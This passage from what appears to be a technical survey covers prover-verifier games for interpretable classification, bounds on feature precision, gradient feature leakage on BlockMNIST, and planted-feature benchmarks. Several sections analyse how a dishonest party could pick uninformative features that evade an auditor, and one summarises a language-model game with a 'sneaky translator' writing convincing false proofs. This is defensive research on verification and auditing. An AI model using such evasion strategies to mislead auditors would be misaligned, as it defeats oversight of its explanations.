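| COCOLogic | 42.6 | 75.4 | 58.8 | 70.1 | 65.8 |

The Neural Concept Verifier's soundness was at least 97.9% on every dataset. The pixel version also had 96% soundness on CIFAR-100, but its completeness there was only 15%, which again shows that soundness means little by itself.

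The comparison with pixels is somewhat uneven. The pixel version could show only 32 of 1,024 pixels on CIFAR-100 and 1,000 of about 50,000 on ImageNet-1k. For photographs, the Neural Concept Verifier also gets its concepts from CLIP, a large model pretrained on images and text, which may explain why it beat the ordinary network on CIFAR-100. The concept bottleneck models used a sparser version of those concepts.

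On the computer-generated scenes, the concept models used the same concepts as the Neural Concept Verifier, and the non-linear concept model was nearly as accurate as the verifier. Most of the verifier's advantage over the linear concept model therefore seems to come from Arthur being non-linear rather than from the game. A linear classifier cannot represent XOR, for example. In a small test with an XOR rule about coloured shapes, a linear classifier was 77% accurate and a small neural network was 95% accurate.

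The game may have helped reduce reliance on shortcuts. Turan and colleagues trained models on scenes where an irrelevant property, such as the colour of a cube, predicted the class, then tested them on scenes where it did not. When 5% of the CLEVR-Hans3 training scenes lacked the shortcut, accuracy fell by 0.7 percentage points for the Neural Concept Verifier and by 2.3 for the non-linear concept model. When every training scene had the shortcut, accuracy fell by 5.2 points for the Neural Concept Verifier and by 3.7 for the non-linear concept model. The non-linear concept model also had the higher test accuracy in this last setting, 95.0% against 94.2%, although Turan and colleagues write that their method had the highest in every setting. A shortcut that works throughout the training data is an informative feature there, so the game does not penalise Merlin for selecting it.

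Turan and colleagues do not calculate the information guarantees for these experiments and use the theory as motivation. CLIP gives each concept a continuous score, so two images almost never have exactly the same values for the selected concepts, and the precision of a selection cannot be estimated by counting matching images. The min-max theorem covers every possible Morgana, but the experiments measure soundness against one trained Morgana, although there are more than 10^92 ways to choose 32 concepts from a vocabulary of 10,000. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* similarly examines whether a guarantee limits false acceptance for every strategy of the prover.

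*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) applies a similar game to the written solutions of language models. One model solves a problem, and a second, the "faithful translator", rewrites the solution as a proof that is easier to check. A "sneaky translator" writes convincing proofs of wrong answers, and a verifier learns to tell the two kinds of proof apart. The paper proves that the players are in equilibrium exactly when the faithful translator preserves the original solution and the system is complete and sound. Like the work of Anil and others, this result concerns equilibria, so it does not measure how reliable the proofs are if training stops before reaching equilibrium.

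## How correlated features weaken the guarantee

The min-max theorem guarantees informative features only on the inputs that remain after removing Arthur's failures. Wäldchen and colleagues use a small set of drawings to show that the features can be useless on the full data, even if Arthur rarely fails.

### Fish and fruit

The dataset has 14 equally likely images of six different fish and six different fruits. A feature is one particular fish or fruit.

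| Class | Six images with one item | One image with six items |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | A different fish in each | All six fruits |
| +1 | A different fruit in each | All six fish |

Each fish appears twice, once alone in a negative image and once with the other five fish in a positive image. The fruits follow the same pattern with the classes swapped. Each feature therefore has a precision of ½ and gives no information about the class.

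Merlin and Arthur can still classify most of the images. Merlin shows a fish for negative images and a fruit for positive ones, and Arthur answers −1 to any fish and +1 to any fruit. This fails only on the two images with six items, which are 1 in 7 of the 14 images. The image with six fruits is negative but contains no fish, so Merlin cannot get Arthur to answer −1, while Morgana can show a fruit and make him answer +1.

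The min-max theorem still holds, because in the 12 other images a fish always means −1. But on the full data the average precision is ½, far below the 6/7 one might expect from the failure rate. With 99 fish and 99 fruits, Arthur would fail on only 1 image in 100, and the precision would still be ½.

Arthur accepts any fish, so completeness and soundness depend on all the fish together. Six of the seven images with a fish are negative, so "contains a fish" would have a precision of 6/7 if the feature space included it, as Wäldchen's abstract certificates allow. But the explanation shows one particular fish, which is equally common in both classes.

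### Asymmetric feature correlation

The asymmetric feature correlation κ measures how far a group of features can differ from its members in this way. Let F be a set of features, and let F* be all the inputs that contain at least one of them. For a class l and a feature z in F, define

κ_l(z, F) = P(z ⊆ x given x in F* and class −l) / P(z ⊆ x given x in F* and class l).

The numerator is high if the features in F occur together in the same few inputs of the other class, and the denominator is low if they are spread over many inputs of class l. For example, let F be the six fish and l = −1. The only positive image in F* contains every fish, so the numerator is 1. Each fish appears in one of the six negative images in F*, so the denominator is 1/6 and the ratio is 6.

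The ratio can also be explained more simply. A single fish appears in one positive image for every negative one, whereas the fish as a group appear in one positive image for every six negative ones. Dividing 1 by 1/6 gives the ratio of 6.

The full definition is

κ = max over l and F of E[ max over z in F with z ⊆ y of κ_l(z, F) ],

where y is a random input from class l and F*. For each y, the inner maximum takes the feature in y with the highest ratio. The expectation averages these ratios over the inputs, so that very rare features don't count for too much. The outer maximum then looks for the class and the set of features with the highest average. Each negative image with a fish contains only one, so the average for the fish is 6. The fruits give the same value for l = +1. No other set does better, so κ = 6.

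κ is hard to compute for real data because there are so many sets F to consider. Wäldchen and colleagues prove that κ is at most K, the largest number of features in any one input. In the expectation, each feature is weighted by the share of inputs for which it has the highest ratio. That share cannot exceed the share of inputs that contain the feature, which is the denominator of κ_l(z, F), so each feature contributes at most the numerator of its ratio. The numerators sum to the average number of features from F in an input of the other class, which is at most K. The fish example reaches this limit, since K = 6.

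K depends on the feature space. If features are rectangles of a fixed size in an image with d pixels, K is about d. If any run of consecutive words in a text of d words can be a feature, the blog post *Interactive Classification 3* puts K at about d². If any subset of pixels can be a feature, K is 2^d, which is far too large to be useful.

In such a feature space, κ can also be very large. Suppose each image has 20 pixels. One class contains the fully red image, and the other consists of all images with exactly ten red pixels. There are 184,756 ways to choose ten pixels. Each set of ten red pixels appears in only one image in the second class, but all of these sets appear in the fully red image, so κ is at least 184,756.

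### Morgana's relative success rate

The relative success rate α replaces the min-max theorem's perfect Morgana with a comparison between Morgana and Merlin. Let F_l be the features that Merlin uses to convince Arthur of class l, and let F_l* be the inputs that contain at least one of them. Then α is the lower of the two values, one for each class l, of

The ratio is the probability that Morgana convinces Arthur of l, given that x is in F_l* and has class −l, divided by the probability that Merlin convinces Arthur of l, given that x is in F_l* and has class l.

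If Merlin succeeds on 90% of these inputs and Morgana on 45%, the ratio is 0.5. Morgana only has to find the kind of features that Merlin finds, about as often as Merlin does. In the fish and fruit data, both always succeed on these inputs, so α = 1.

Wäldchen and colleagues argue that α should usually be large if Morgana's algorithm is at least as powerful as Merlin's. A simple Morgana might test n random features from each input. If an input has K features and only one would convince Arthur, this search succeeds with probability at most n/K. (The paper prints the inverse of this ratio.)

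Another of their examples shows that more computing power isn't always enough. Each negative image has k non-zero pixels, whose values add up to a fixed number s. Each also has a positive partner with the same k pixels and many other non-zero ones. Merlin shows all k non-zero pixels of a negative image, or any k + 1 non-zero pixels of a positive one. Arthur answers −1 if the values add up to s and +1 if he sees k + 1 pixels, and he is always right.

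Merlin's features for the negative class have a precision of only ½, because each also occurs in the positive partner. To exploit this, Morgana must find k pixels in a positive image whose values add up to s. This is a version of the subset sum problem, which is NP-hard, while Merlin's task is trivial. An auditor with far more computing power than the company could therefore still fail to expose these features. Wäldchen and colleagues expect such cases to be unusual in real data.

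### A lower bound on precision

Let ε_c be the completeness error, meaning 1 minus completeness, and let ε_s be the soundness error. Both refer to the worse of the two classes. With the class imbalance B, the theorem is

average precision ≥ 1 − ε_c − (κε_s/α) / (1 − ε_c + κε_s/(αB)).

The proof starts with the features that convince Arthur of class l. At least 1 − ε_c of the inputs in class l contain one, because Merlin succeeds that often. Morgana succeeds on at most ε_s of the other class. Since she may miss some of these features, dividing by α gives a limit on how common they are there relative to class l:

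(share of the other class in F_l*) / (share of class l in F_l*) ≤ ε_s / (α(1 − ε_c)).

This limit applies to the features as a group, and multiplying it by κ gives a limit on the average for individual features. With balanced classes, a ratio of r means an input with the feature belongs to the wrong class with probability r/(1 + r), which produces the fraction in the theorem. The separate ε_c term accounts for the inputs where Merlin fails, whose features could have a precision of zero.

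The table shows the guarantee when both errors are 0.05 and B = 1. With these values fixed, the guarantee depends only on the ratio κ/α, so halving α has the same effect as doubling κ. The last column uses the entropy bound from the section on feature subsets to convert precision into class information.

| κ/α | Average precision at least | Average class information at least (bits) |
|---|---|---|
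| 1 | 0.90 | 0.53 |
| 5 | 0.74 | 0.18 |
| 10 | 0.61 | 0.03 |
| 20 | 0.44 | 0 |

When κ/α is about 16, the guaranteed precision is ½, which the empty feature also achieves. Class imbalance lowers the guarantee further. For B = 3 and κ/α = 10, the guarantee is 0.50, below the 0.625 that the empty feature achieves with this imbalance.

Using K in place of κ is rarely practical, even when K is only about d. For rectangles of a fixed size in 28 by 28 pixel images, K is about 784. Guaranteeing a precision of 0.9 would then require a soundness error below about 1 in 7,000, assuming perfect completeness, balanced classes and α = 1. Confirming an error that low would take tens of thousands of test images per class.

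The fish and fruit data show that the theorem leaves little room for improvement. With n fish and n fruits, both errors are 1/(n + 1) and κ = n, so the guaranteed precision is

½ − 1/(n + 1).

The bound is 0.36 for n = 6 and 0.49 for n = 99. As n grows, it approaches the true value, which is ½ for every n.

Wäldchen and colleagues also adapt the result to biased test data. They measure a feature's bias as the difference between the probability of a class given that feature in the dataset and the same probability in reality. The feature's real precision is at least its precision in the dataset minus this bias. If Merlin selects a strange feature, such as the water around a ship, and the theorem guarantees high precision, the feature may therefore reveal a flaw in the dataset.

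### The same problem in other games

Other games between selectors and classifiers have similar weaknesses. In a 2019 design by Yu and others, a selector sends part of the input to a cooperative classifier and the rest to an adversarial one. The selector tries to help the first classifier and keep the second from doing much better than chance. With the fish and fruit data, the selector can again send a fish or a fruit to the cooperative classifier. This leaves nothing of an image with one item, so the adversary can determine the class only for the two images with six items.

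In debate, which Irving and others proposed in 2018, the classifier receives features from both sides at once. Wäldchen and colleagues give an example in which Merlin always wins with uninformative features. Each input is a pair of numbers, and each number also occurs in an input of the other class. For example, (3, 4) is negative and (3, 2) is positive. Merlin shows the smaller number, and Arthur assumes that the input is the pair with the largest sum that fits what he has seen.

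For (3, 4), Merlin shows the 3, and Arthur correctly chooses (3, 4) over (3, 2). For (3, 2), Merlin shows the 2. If Morgana adds the 3, she only completes the pair and helps Arthur identify it. In the Merlin-Arthur game, by contrast, Morgana could mislead him by showing the 3 alone.

### A test on handwritten digits

Wäldchen and colleagues compared the theorem with measured precision on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They used two pairs of digits, 2 against 4 and 6 against 9, and estimated precision by counting matching images. They varied the number of pixels Merlin and Morgana could show, and built the two selectors in three ways:

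- both were optimisers;
- both were neural networks;
- Merlin was a network and Morgana an optimiser.

The bound was close to the measured precision when the selectors could show many pixels, but fell sharply when they could show only a few. One reason is that Arthur then tended to stop recognising one digit while still recognising the other. The theorem uses the completeness of the worse class, so this lowered the bound even though some features remained precise.

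The bound was tightest when both selectors used the same method. It was too pessimistic for the mixed pair, because the Merlin network had to apply what it had learned from the training images, while Morgana could search the test images directly.

In every case the bound stayed below the measured precision. Wäldchen and colleagues take this as evidence for their assumption that κ and α don't become extreme, although they want tests on more datasets. (They write the assumption as an upper limit on both, but the theorem needs an upper limit on 1/α.) The evidence is weak because they did not measure κ or α and don't state which values they used to plot the bound. A dataset can also have a very large κ that doesn't affect the result, if Merlin never uses the features responsible. The experiment suggests only that these selectors did not exploit such features on two pairs of digits.

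Another experiment, with the digits 1 to 5, tested whether Morgana prevents codes. It compared Arthur's accuracy with how uncertain the digit is given the selected feature. If Arthur does much better than the feature allows, Merlin's choice of feature must be conveying extra information. Without Morgana, Arthur's error rate stayed low even when the features were uninformative. With Morgana and a soundness error below 0.05, the extra information fell to zero even for small features, and Arthur made more mistakes.

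### The difficulty of finding deceptive features

Merlin and Arthur can exploit a large κ only if they find the right set of features, which Wäldchen proves is computationally hard in the worst case. He uses the graph of inputs and certificates from the first section and considers one class at a time. Merlin assigns a certificate to each input in the class, and Arthur decides which certificates to accept. Soundness is the share of inputs outside the class that have no accepted certificate, which amounts to assuming a perfect Morgana.

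In deceptive certificate selection, Merlin and Arthur work together to make the average precision as low as possible while keeping completeness and soundness above given limits. Wäldchen shows that an algorithm for this problem would also solve densest-k-subgraph, the known hard problem of finding the k nodes in a graph with the most edges between them.

The proof turns each node of this graph into an input outside the class, and each line into two inputs inside the class and two certificates. The "honest" certificate applies only to the two inputs inside the class, so its precision is 1. The "deceptive" certificate also applies to the two outside inputs that come from the nodes at the ends of the line, so its precision is ½.

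The completeness limit is so strict that Arthur must accept every certificate Merlin uses. The soundness limit lets these certificates apply to at most k outside inputs. Merlin can therefore use deceptive certificates only for lines between some set of k nodes, so he wants the set with the most lines.

Suppose the nodes a, b and c are all connected to each other, d is connected only to c, and k = 3. Choosing a, b and c gives three deceptive certificates and one honest one, for an average precision of 0.625. Choosing b, c and d gives two deceptive certificates and an average precision of 0.75. The better choice is easy to find in a graph this small, but no known algorithm can find it quickly in every case when the graph is large.

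Finding the largest possible shortfall in precision exactly is NP-hard. Approximating it is also hard under the Dense-vs-Random conjecture, which says that dense subgraphs are hard to detect in random graphs. Under this conjecture, no fast algorithm can always come within a factor of m^(1/8 − ε) of the largest shortfall, where m is the number of certificates and ε is any positive number. Ignoring constants, this factor is about 10 for 100 million certificates.

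A dishonest company might instead fix how uninformative its features should be and make soundness as high as possible, so that an auditor notices nothing. Wäldchen proves that this version is hard to approximate within a factor of m^(1/4 − ε), assuming a stronger form of the conjecture. The proof uses the problem of choosing k sets from a collection so that their union is as small as possible.

### Why the hardness result does not settle the matter

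These theorems rule out a fast algorithm that succeeds on every dataset, but deception may still be easy on a particular one. In the fish and fruit data, for example, the deceptive strategy is obvious. Wäldchen points out that classification is itself NP-hard in the worst case, yet trained models classify real data well. A stronger argument would have to show that deception is hard on typical datasets, which requires knowing what their graphs look like.

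The approximation factor is also small compared with how much correlation can increase the shortfall in precision. With 99 fish and 99 fruits, the group of fish has a precision of 0.99, a shortfall of 0.01, while each fish has a shortfall of 0.5. In examples like this, the ratio between the two shortfalls grows in proportion to the number of certificates. The eighth root of 198 is only about 2, so even if the theorem applied exactly to a dataset of this size, a fast algorithm could still achieve a shortfall of 0.25. Wäldchen acknowledges this gap but argues that features only need to be clearly better than uninformative. His conclusion that Merlin's features will be far from uninformative doesn't follow from a worst-case result.

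A second obstacle to deception is that the strategy must work on new data. Merlin and Arthur might find a set of features that works on the training images but not on the test images, where researchers measure completeness and soundness. *Interactive Classification 3* gives this as a reason to expect a small κ in real datasets, but calls the argument highly speculative and notes that nobody had verified it on real data.

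Researchers who could measure κ directly would not need the theorem's bound on precision. To calculate κ, even for only the features Merlin uses, they would need to know how often each feature occurs in each class, and they could compute the precision itself from those frequencies.

Turan and colleagues, whose 2026 system applies the game to concepts, write that κ and α cannot in general be estimated from data, and they estimate neither. They suggest that κ is at most the number of active concepts in an input. This is correct if each feature is a single concept, but Merlin selects sets of concepts, and 12 concepts have 4,096 subsets. They also cite Merlin and Morgana's shared network architecture as informal evidence that α is close to 1, but the subset sum example shows that equally powerful selectors can have very different success rates.

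With many classes, the bound can be uninformative whatever the value of κ. Turan and colleagues apply it to one class against all the others. With 1,000 equally common classes, which is roughly the case in ImageNet-1k, always answering "another class" is right 99.9% of the time, so the theorem guarantees some class information only if the average precision is above 0.999. Their completeness on ImageNet-1k was 67%, and for a class that Arthur recognises that often, the guaranteed precision is at most 0.67.

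## Gradients when the informative feature changes position

In many images, the part that determines the class can appear anywhere, so the correct explanation differs from one input to the next. The Merlin-Arthur game allows for this because Merlin selects a feature separately for each input. The gradient of a non-linear classifier also varies with the input, and researchers often rank pixels by the size of their gradients. *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* (Shah, Jain and Netrapalli, 2021) tests the assumption behind this practice, labelled (A), that coordinates with larger gradients are more relevant to the prediction than coordinates with smaller ones.

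Shah and colleagues ask whether, in the image being explained, the top-ranked pixels contain the information about the label. The assumption would be true by definition if "relevant" meant only that f responds strongly to a tiny change in a pixel.

### A digit block and a null block

Each image in the BlockMNIST dataset consists of two blocks of 28 by 28 pixels, one above the other. The signal block shows a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the label. The null block shows a square with lines through it, whatever the label. The signal block is placed at the top or bottom at random, with equal probability.

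Shah and colleagues trained a multilayer perceptron, a network of fully connected layers, and ResNet18, a common image network. They trained each both in the ordinary way and adversarially, on images altered within a small limit to make the network fail. All the networks reached 99.99% accuracy, and blacking out the null block changed almost none of their predictions. Even so, the ordinary networks' gradients highlighted both blocks, while the adversarially trained networks' gradients highlighted only the digit. Averaged over the test images, a significantly larger share of the top-ranked pixels fell in the null block for the ordinary networks.

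In a control dataset where the digit was always on top, the gradients of ordinary networks highlighted the digit and not the null block. These networks had learned to rely on position, since their accuracy fell from 100% to about 55% when the digit was at the bottom.

Shah and colleagues attribute this to feature leakage, in which the gradient at one input also marks places where the signal appears in other inputs. They ruled out randomness left over from the start of training as the cause, because the gradients before and after training were uncorrelated. Leakage also appeared with other digits, with all ten digits, and with five other attribution methods, including integrated gradients and SmoothGrad.

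The gradient describes f correctly, since drawing part of a digit in the null block might well change the output. Shah and colleagues accept that this behaviour seems natural in hindsight, but warn that users could take the null block to be important for the prediction. The statistical association property doesn't rule out the leak, because pixels in both halves of the image depend on the label across the dataset. Only the values in a particular image show which half contains the digit.

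### A proof of feature leakage

Shah and colleagues use a simpler distribution for the proof. An input has d blocks, each a vector, and the label y is −1 or +1 with equal probability. One of the first d/2 blocks, chosen at random, contains y times a fixed unit vector u. Every block also contains noise of length at most η, and the last d/2 blocks contain only noise.

The smallest version in the experiments has ten blocks of one number each and no noise. Each input is all zeros except for a +1 or −1 in one of the first five positions. If the third position is +1, the partial input {x3 = 1} has precision 1 for the label, while {x1 = 0} has precision ½. A correct explanation should therefore include x3.

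The network has one hidden layer. Each hidden unit computes w·max(0, r·x + b), where r contains its input weights, b is a constant and w is its output weight. As the number of units goes to infinity, the network becomes a probability distribution over units, and f(x) is their average output. Earlier work by Chizat and Bach shows that if training converges in this limit, it reaches a max-margin classifier. Such a classifier maximizes the smallest value of y·f(x) over the inputs, among networks in which (w, r, b) has length one for every unit.

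The theorem states that if η < 1/(10d), there is a max-margin classifier whose gradient has the same non-zero length in each of the first d/2 blocks and is zero in the rest. The gradient therefore shows which blocks can contain the signal, but not which one contains it in a given input.

The proof has three main steps.

1. Shah and colleagues propose a network with two equally common kinds of unit. One kind adds up the first d/2 blocks, measured along u, and the other is its mirror image. In the ten-number example, f(x) is proportional to max(0, 1 + s) − max(0, 1 − s), where s is the sum of the first five coordinates. This equals 2s whenever s is between −1 and 1.
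2. To show that this network has the largest margin, they put equal weight on the hardest positive and negative inputs for each signal position. It is then enough to check that no other unit of length one has a higher average margin on these inputs.
3. They take an arbitrary unit and improve it by removing its weights on the noise blocks, making the remaining weights positive and averaging any two that differ. The best unit therefore gives every possible signal position the same weight, and the gradient has the same pattern as these weights.

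Equal weights are best because the length of each unit's weight vector is limited. With five positions, the weights in a vector of length 1 sum to 1 if all the weight is on one position and to about 2.24 if it is spread evenly.

The theorem assumes that training converges, and it shows only that one max-margin classifier leaks. In the ten-number experiment, ordinary networks with 10,000 hidden units also gave equal weight to all five positions. Their accuracy was 100%, so prediction errors did not cause the leak.

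Integrated gradients from an all-zero baseline would work in this example, because every coordinate except the signal is zero. This doesn't help with BlockMNIST, where the null block isn't blank.

### What adversarial training changes

The example also suggests why adversarial training helps. An attacker who can change every coordinate by 0.35 can lower the sum of the first five from 1 to −0.75, so a network that adds them up gets the label wrong. A robust network must check each position separately. When Shah and colleagues trained networks against attacks of this size, the gradients highlighted only the signal coordinate.

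The paper does not prove that this always happens. It conjectures that for attacks of nearly 0.5, a max-margin classifier has separate units for each position, which respond only if the coordinate at that position exceeds 1/3 in absolute value. It proves that the gradient of this classifier is non-zero only at the signal.

The conjecture as printed fails when there are five positions. An attack of nearly 0.5 can reduce the signal to about 0.5 and set the other four coordinates to about −0.5. The four wrong responses then outweigh the correct one. This classifier fails against any attack above 0.4. A threshold of ½ would fix this and leave the gradient non-zero only at the signal.

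### DiffROAR

Ordinary photographs don't come with a known signal block, so Shah and colleagues tested assumption (A) on them by adapting remove-and-retrain (ROAR), a method that Hooker and others introduced in 2019. Their version, DiffROAR, ranks the pixels of every image by gradient and makes two copies of the dataset. One copy keeps the top k% of pixels in each image, and the other keeps the bottom k%, with zeros everywhere else. They train a new network on each copy and calculate

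DiffROAR = accuracy with the top k% − accuracy with the bottom k%.

A random ranking scores zero on average, and a negative score means that the pixels with small gradients were more useful for predicting the label. Ordinary networks had mixed results:

| Dataset | Network | DiffROAR |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | MLP | Positive for every k below 100% |
| Fashion MNIST (clothing) | MLP | No better than random for most k |
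| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | ResNet50 | Negative for k below 40% |
| ImageNet-10 (photographs) | ResNet18 | Negative for k below 40% |

Adversarially trained networks did considerably better on all four datasets, and their scores rose with the size of the attacks used in training. On SVHN with k = 10%, they scored roughly 10 to 30 percentage points higher than the ordinary network.

Retraining avoids testing a network on masked images unlike any it has seen, but the new network may not use the same features as the original, as Shah and colleagues acknowledge. They also tried the test without retraining, but the results varied between architectures, and ordinary MLPs then satisfied assumption (A).

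A retrained network can also use the shape of the mask, as with the codes between selectors and classifiers. Suppose a perfect ranking puts the pixels of a white digit above those of a grey background. Keeping only the low-ranked pixels leaves a hole in the shape of the digit, so the new network can still recognise the digit and the perfect ranking gets a poor score. At k = 50%, the mask that keeps the high-ranked pixels and the mask that keeps the low-ranked pixels are complements, so their shapes contain the same information.

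Shah and colleagues found similar results on CIFAR-10 when they filled the gaps with random noise instead of zeros. But noise may also reveal the shape of a gap. The negative scores on photographs are therefore weaker evidence against gradients than the BlockMNIST results, where the informative block is known and no retraining is needed.

### Signal, distractor and the Bayes-optimal classifier

Two papers from 2023 tried to define the informative part of each input and explain when gradients highlight it. *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju, 2023) assumes that realistic images lie on a manifold, a lower-dimensional surface within the space of all possible images. It proves that a classifier's gradient points along the manifold exactly when the classifier is relatively insensitive to small noise that points away from the manifold.

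The result follows from a linear approximation. Small noise v changes the output by about ∇f(x)·v, where ∇f(x) is the gradient. If v is Gaussian with standard deviation σ in every direction, the average squared change is σ² times the squared length of the gradient. If we keep only the part of the noise that points away from the manifold, the average is σ² times the squared length of the gradient's component in those directions. Dividing the second average by the first gives the share of the gradient's squared length that comes from this component.

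Srinivas and colleagues hide the smallest set of coordinates in each input that leaves the rest independent of the label. The hidden coordinates are the signal, and the rest are the distractor. A second theorem shows that the gradient of a Bayes-optimal classifier lies entirely in the signal.

This cannot be true in general. In the Gaussian model with a suppressor, x2 is the distractor because hiding x1 leaves only x2, which is independent of the label. Yet the Bayes-optimal classifier gives x2 a non-zero weight. Srinivas and colleagues make a similar mistake when they argue that a linear model gives zero weight to every coordinate uncorrelated with the label.

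A signal that changes position causes a related problem. Take the ten-number example and add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every coordinate. The log odds of the label +1 are then

log Σ exp(x_i/σ²) − log Σ exp(−x_i/σ²),

where both sums run over the first five positions. The table compares gradients at the input with x3 = 1 and zeros elsewhere, scaled so that the third entry is 1.

| Classifier | Gradient in the first five positions | Share of squared gradient outside x3 |
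|---|---|---|
| Max-margin network from the theorem | (1, 1, 1, 1, 1) | 80% |
| Bayes-optimal with σ = 0.3 | (¼, ¼, 1, ¼, ¼) | 20% |
| Network with separate thresholds | (0, 0, 1, 0, 0) | 0% |

The Bayes-optimal classifier still has gradients outside the signal's position because it must account for the chance that a −1 is hidden in the noise at one of the other four positions. The second theorem does not strictly apply here, since hiding the largest coordinate leaves the others almost, but not exactly, independent of the label.

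The experiments support a weaker claim about robust training. With moderate robust training on CIFAR-10, networks became less sensitive to noise pointing away from the manifold, and their gradients looked more like those of an image-generating model. With stronger training, they also became insensitive to changes along the manifold, their accuracy fell sharply, and their gradients looked less like the generative model's. In another experiment, the letter "A" was added to images of digits as a distractor. An adversarially trained network was much less sensitive to noise on the letter, relative to noise on the digit, than an ordinary network. Srinivas and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rigorously explain why robust training has these effects.

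Bhalla, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Discriminative Feature Attributions*, also require the signal to contain all the information the input has about the label, so a suppressor counts as part of the signal. They prove that searching for the smallest sufficient mask recovers the signal if the classifier is Bayes-optimal and robust to the way the search replaces the other pixels. The signal must also be non-redundant, which excludes data with copied features.

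Their method, DiET, alternates between finding masks and retraining the classifier to ignore what the masks remove. In a test on digits placed at random positions on coloured backgrounds, the overlap between the top-ranked pixels and the digit was 0.46 for DiET and 0.12 for plain gradients, where 1 is perfect. However, the digit's pixels don't strictly meet the paper's definition of the signal, because blacking them out leaves a digit-shaped hole that reveals the label. DiET also explains the retrained classifier rather than the original, although the two made the same prediction on 99.6% of these images.

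### Sparse gradients and faithful gradients

*Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors* (2026) still found feature leakage in a network with 99.17% accuracy, where integrated gradients leaked into the null block of BlockMNIST images. Correcting the network with a single cleaned image markedly reduced the leakage without lowering accuracy. Like adversarial training, this correction changes the classifier rather than the explanation method.

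Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, explain one effect of robust training more rigorously. If an attacker can change every pixel by up to ε, the output of a nearly linear classifier can change by up to ε times the sum of the absolute gradients. Training against such attacks therefore favours a small sum, which tends to make many gradients exactly zero.

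They prove a version of this for networks with one hidden layer. As the numbers of training examples and hidden units grow and ε shrinks at a suitable rate, some sequence of trained networks approaches a Bayes-optimal classifier that minimises the average sum of absolute gradients plus a penalty for complexity. The ten-number example shows how this could reduce leakage. If we scale the classifiers to output −1 or +1 on the data, the sum is 5 for the max-margin network and 1.5 for the one with thresholds at 1/3. The theorem assumes that the data fill a whole region, so it doesn't cover this example. It also concerns a variant of adversarial training, with weight decay of comparable strength.

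Sparsity cannot fully explain the BlockMNIST results. Lunk and colleagues found that gradients became sparser when they limited how much an attack could change each pixel, but not when they limited the Euclidean length of the whole change. Shah and colleagues limited the Euclidean length in their main BlockMNIST experiment, and the leak still disappeared.

A sparse gradient can also highlight the wrong pixels. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi, 2026) compared ordinary and adversarially trained networks on three image datasets. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training raised a sparsity index for plain gradients from 0.49 to 0.68. But the gradients' score on ROAD, a faithfulness test that removes pixels without retraining the network, rose only from 0.20 to 0.23. The ROAD score stayed at 0.13 on ImageNette and fell from 0.22 to 0.21 on Fashion MNIST. These differences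 are small compared with the improvements on DiffROAR, although the two tests measure different things.

Bhusal and colleagues asked 65 graduate students whether the gradient maps gave enough information to understand the model's decision. The average rating on a five-point scale was 2.08 for ordinary networks and 2.99 for adversarially trained ones, so the students preferred the sparser maps even though faithfulness had barely changed. The adversarially trained networks were also less accurate on CIFAR-10 (80.5% against 90.9%). Their cleaner gradients come from a different classifier, so they don't show which pixels the ordinary network relied on.

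## Benchmarks with planted features

BlockMNIST is a benchmark with a planted feature. Shah and colleagues put the informative block into each image themselves, so they knew where an explanation should point. Clark, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *EXACT*, describe the general procedure for such tests:

1. Generate labelled inputs by a known rule and record which coordinates carry the label.
2. Train a classifier on part of the data.
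3. Give the classifier and the remaining inputs to an explanation method, which returns a score for every coordinate.
4. Compare the scores with the record.

EXACT is a prototype website for running these tests. Users download the training data and a trained classifier, then upload the code of their explanation method. The site runs the code on test images whose correct explanations it keeps secret, and publishes the results on a leaderboard.

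An early benchmark of this kind, from Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2023), in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, uses images of 8 by 8 pixels:

x = λ₁·a·y + λ₂·d·ρ + λ₃·η.

Here y is the label, −1 or +1, and the signal pattern a consists of two blobs on the left of the image. The distractor pattern d consists of two blobs along the top, and its strength ρ is Gaussian and independent of the label. The last term is noise. The two patterns overlap at the top left, so a classifier can use the top-right blob to remove the distractor from the top-left one. The top-right blob is therefore a suppressor, and a correct explanation includes only the two blobs on the left. Most methods tested, which included LIME, SHAP and Anchors, failed to distinguish the important pixels from the suppressors.

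### T-shapes and L-shapes

*XAI-TRIS* (Clark, Wilming and Haufe, 2023) extends the idea to non-linear problems. Its images contain tetrominoes, the four-block shapes from Tetris. In the simplest case, images in one class have a T near the top left, and images in the other have an L near the bottom right.

There are two ways to combine a shape S with a background N:

- additive: x = αS + (1 − α)N
- multiplicative: x = (1 − αS)N

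S is zero outside the shape, α sets the signal strength, and the multiplication is pixel by pixel. Additive mixing makes the shape brighter than its surroundings, while multiplicative mixing weakens the background inside the shape. If the background is Gaussian noise, multiplicative mixing leaves every pixel with an average of zero in both classes and changes only its spread, which gives a linear classifier very little to use.

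| Scenario | Mixing | What determines the class | Correct pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIN | Additive | T at top left or L at bottom right | Both positions |
| MULT | Multiplicative | T at top left or L at bottom right | Both positions |
| RIGID | Additive | T or L, moved and rotated at random | The shape in that image |
| XOR | Additive | Whether T and L have the same sign | Both shapes |

In the XOR scenario, every image contains both shapes, and each shape is either added to the background or subtracted from it. In LIN and MULT, the correct pixels include the position of the missing shape, because the absence of a T is as informative as the presence of an L. Some methods handle missing shapes badly. For a linear classifier, for example, integrated gradients with a zero baseline multiplies each weight by the pixel's value, so a position tends to score lower when its shape is missing.

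In the XOR scenario, as in the earlier XOR examples, each correct pixel on its own is independent of the label, so a method with the statistical association property would fail the test. In RIGID, the two shapes cover a given pixel equally often, except near the edges of the image, so single pixels also carry almost no information about the label. XAI-TRIS therefore uses a broader definition of importance, under which a pixel is important if it belongs to the shape that determines the label.

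The background can be white noise with independent pixels, smoothed noise, or a photograph. Four scenarios and three backgrounds give 12 problems.

Smoothing the noise creates suppressors. In the LIN scenario with Gaussian noise, the best weights are the inverse of the noise's covariance matrix times the difference between the class averages, so they are zero outside the two shapes if the noise is white. When the noise is smoothed, a background pixel beside a shape contains nearly the same noise as the shape's edge, and the best classifier subtracts that pixel to cancel the noise. Comparing a method's scores on white and smoothed backgrounds shows how much suppressors affect them.

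### Scoring an explanation

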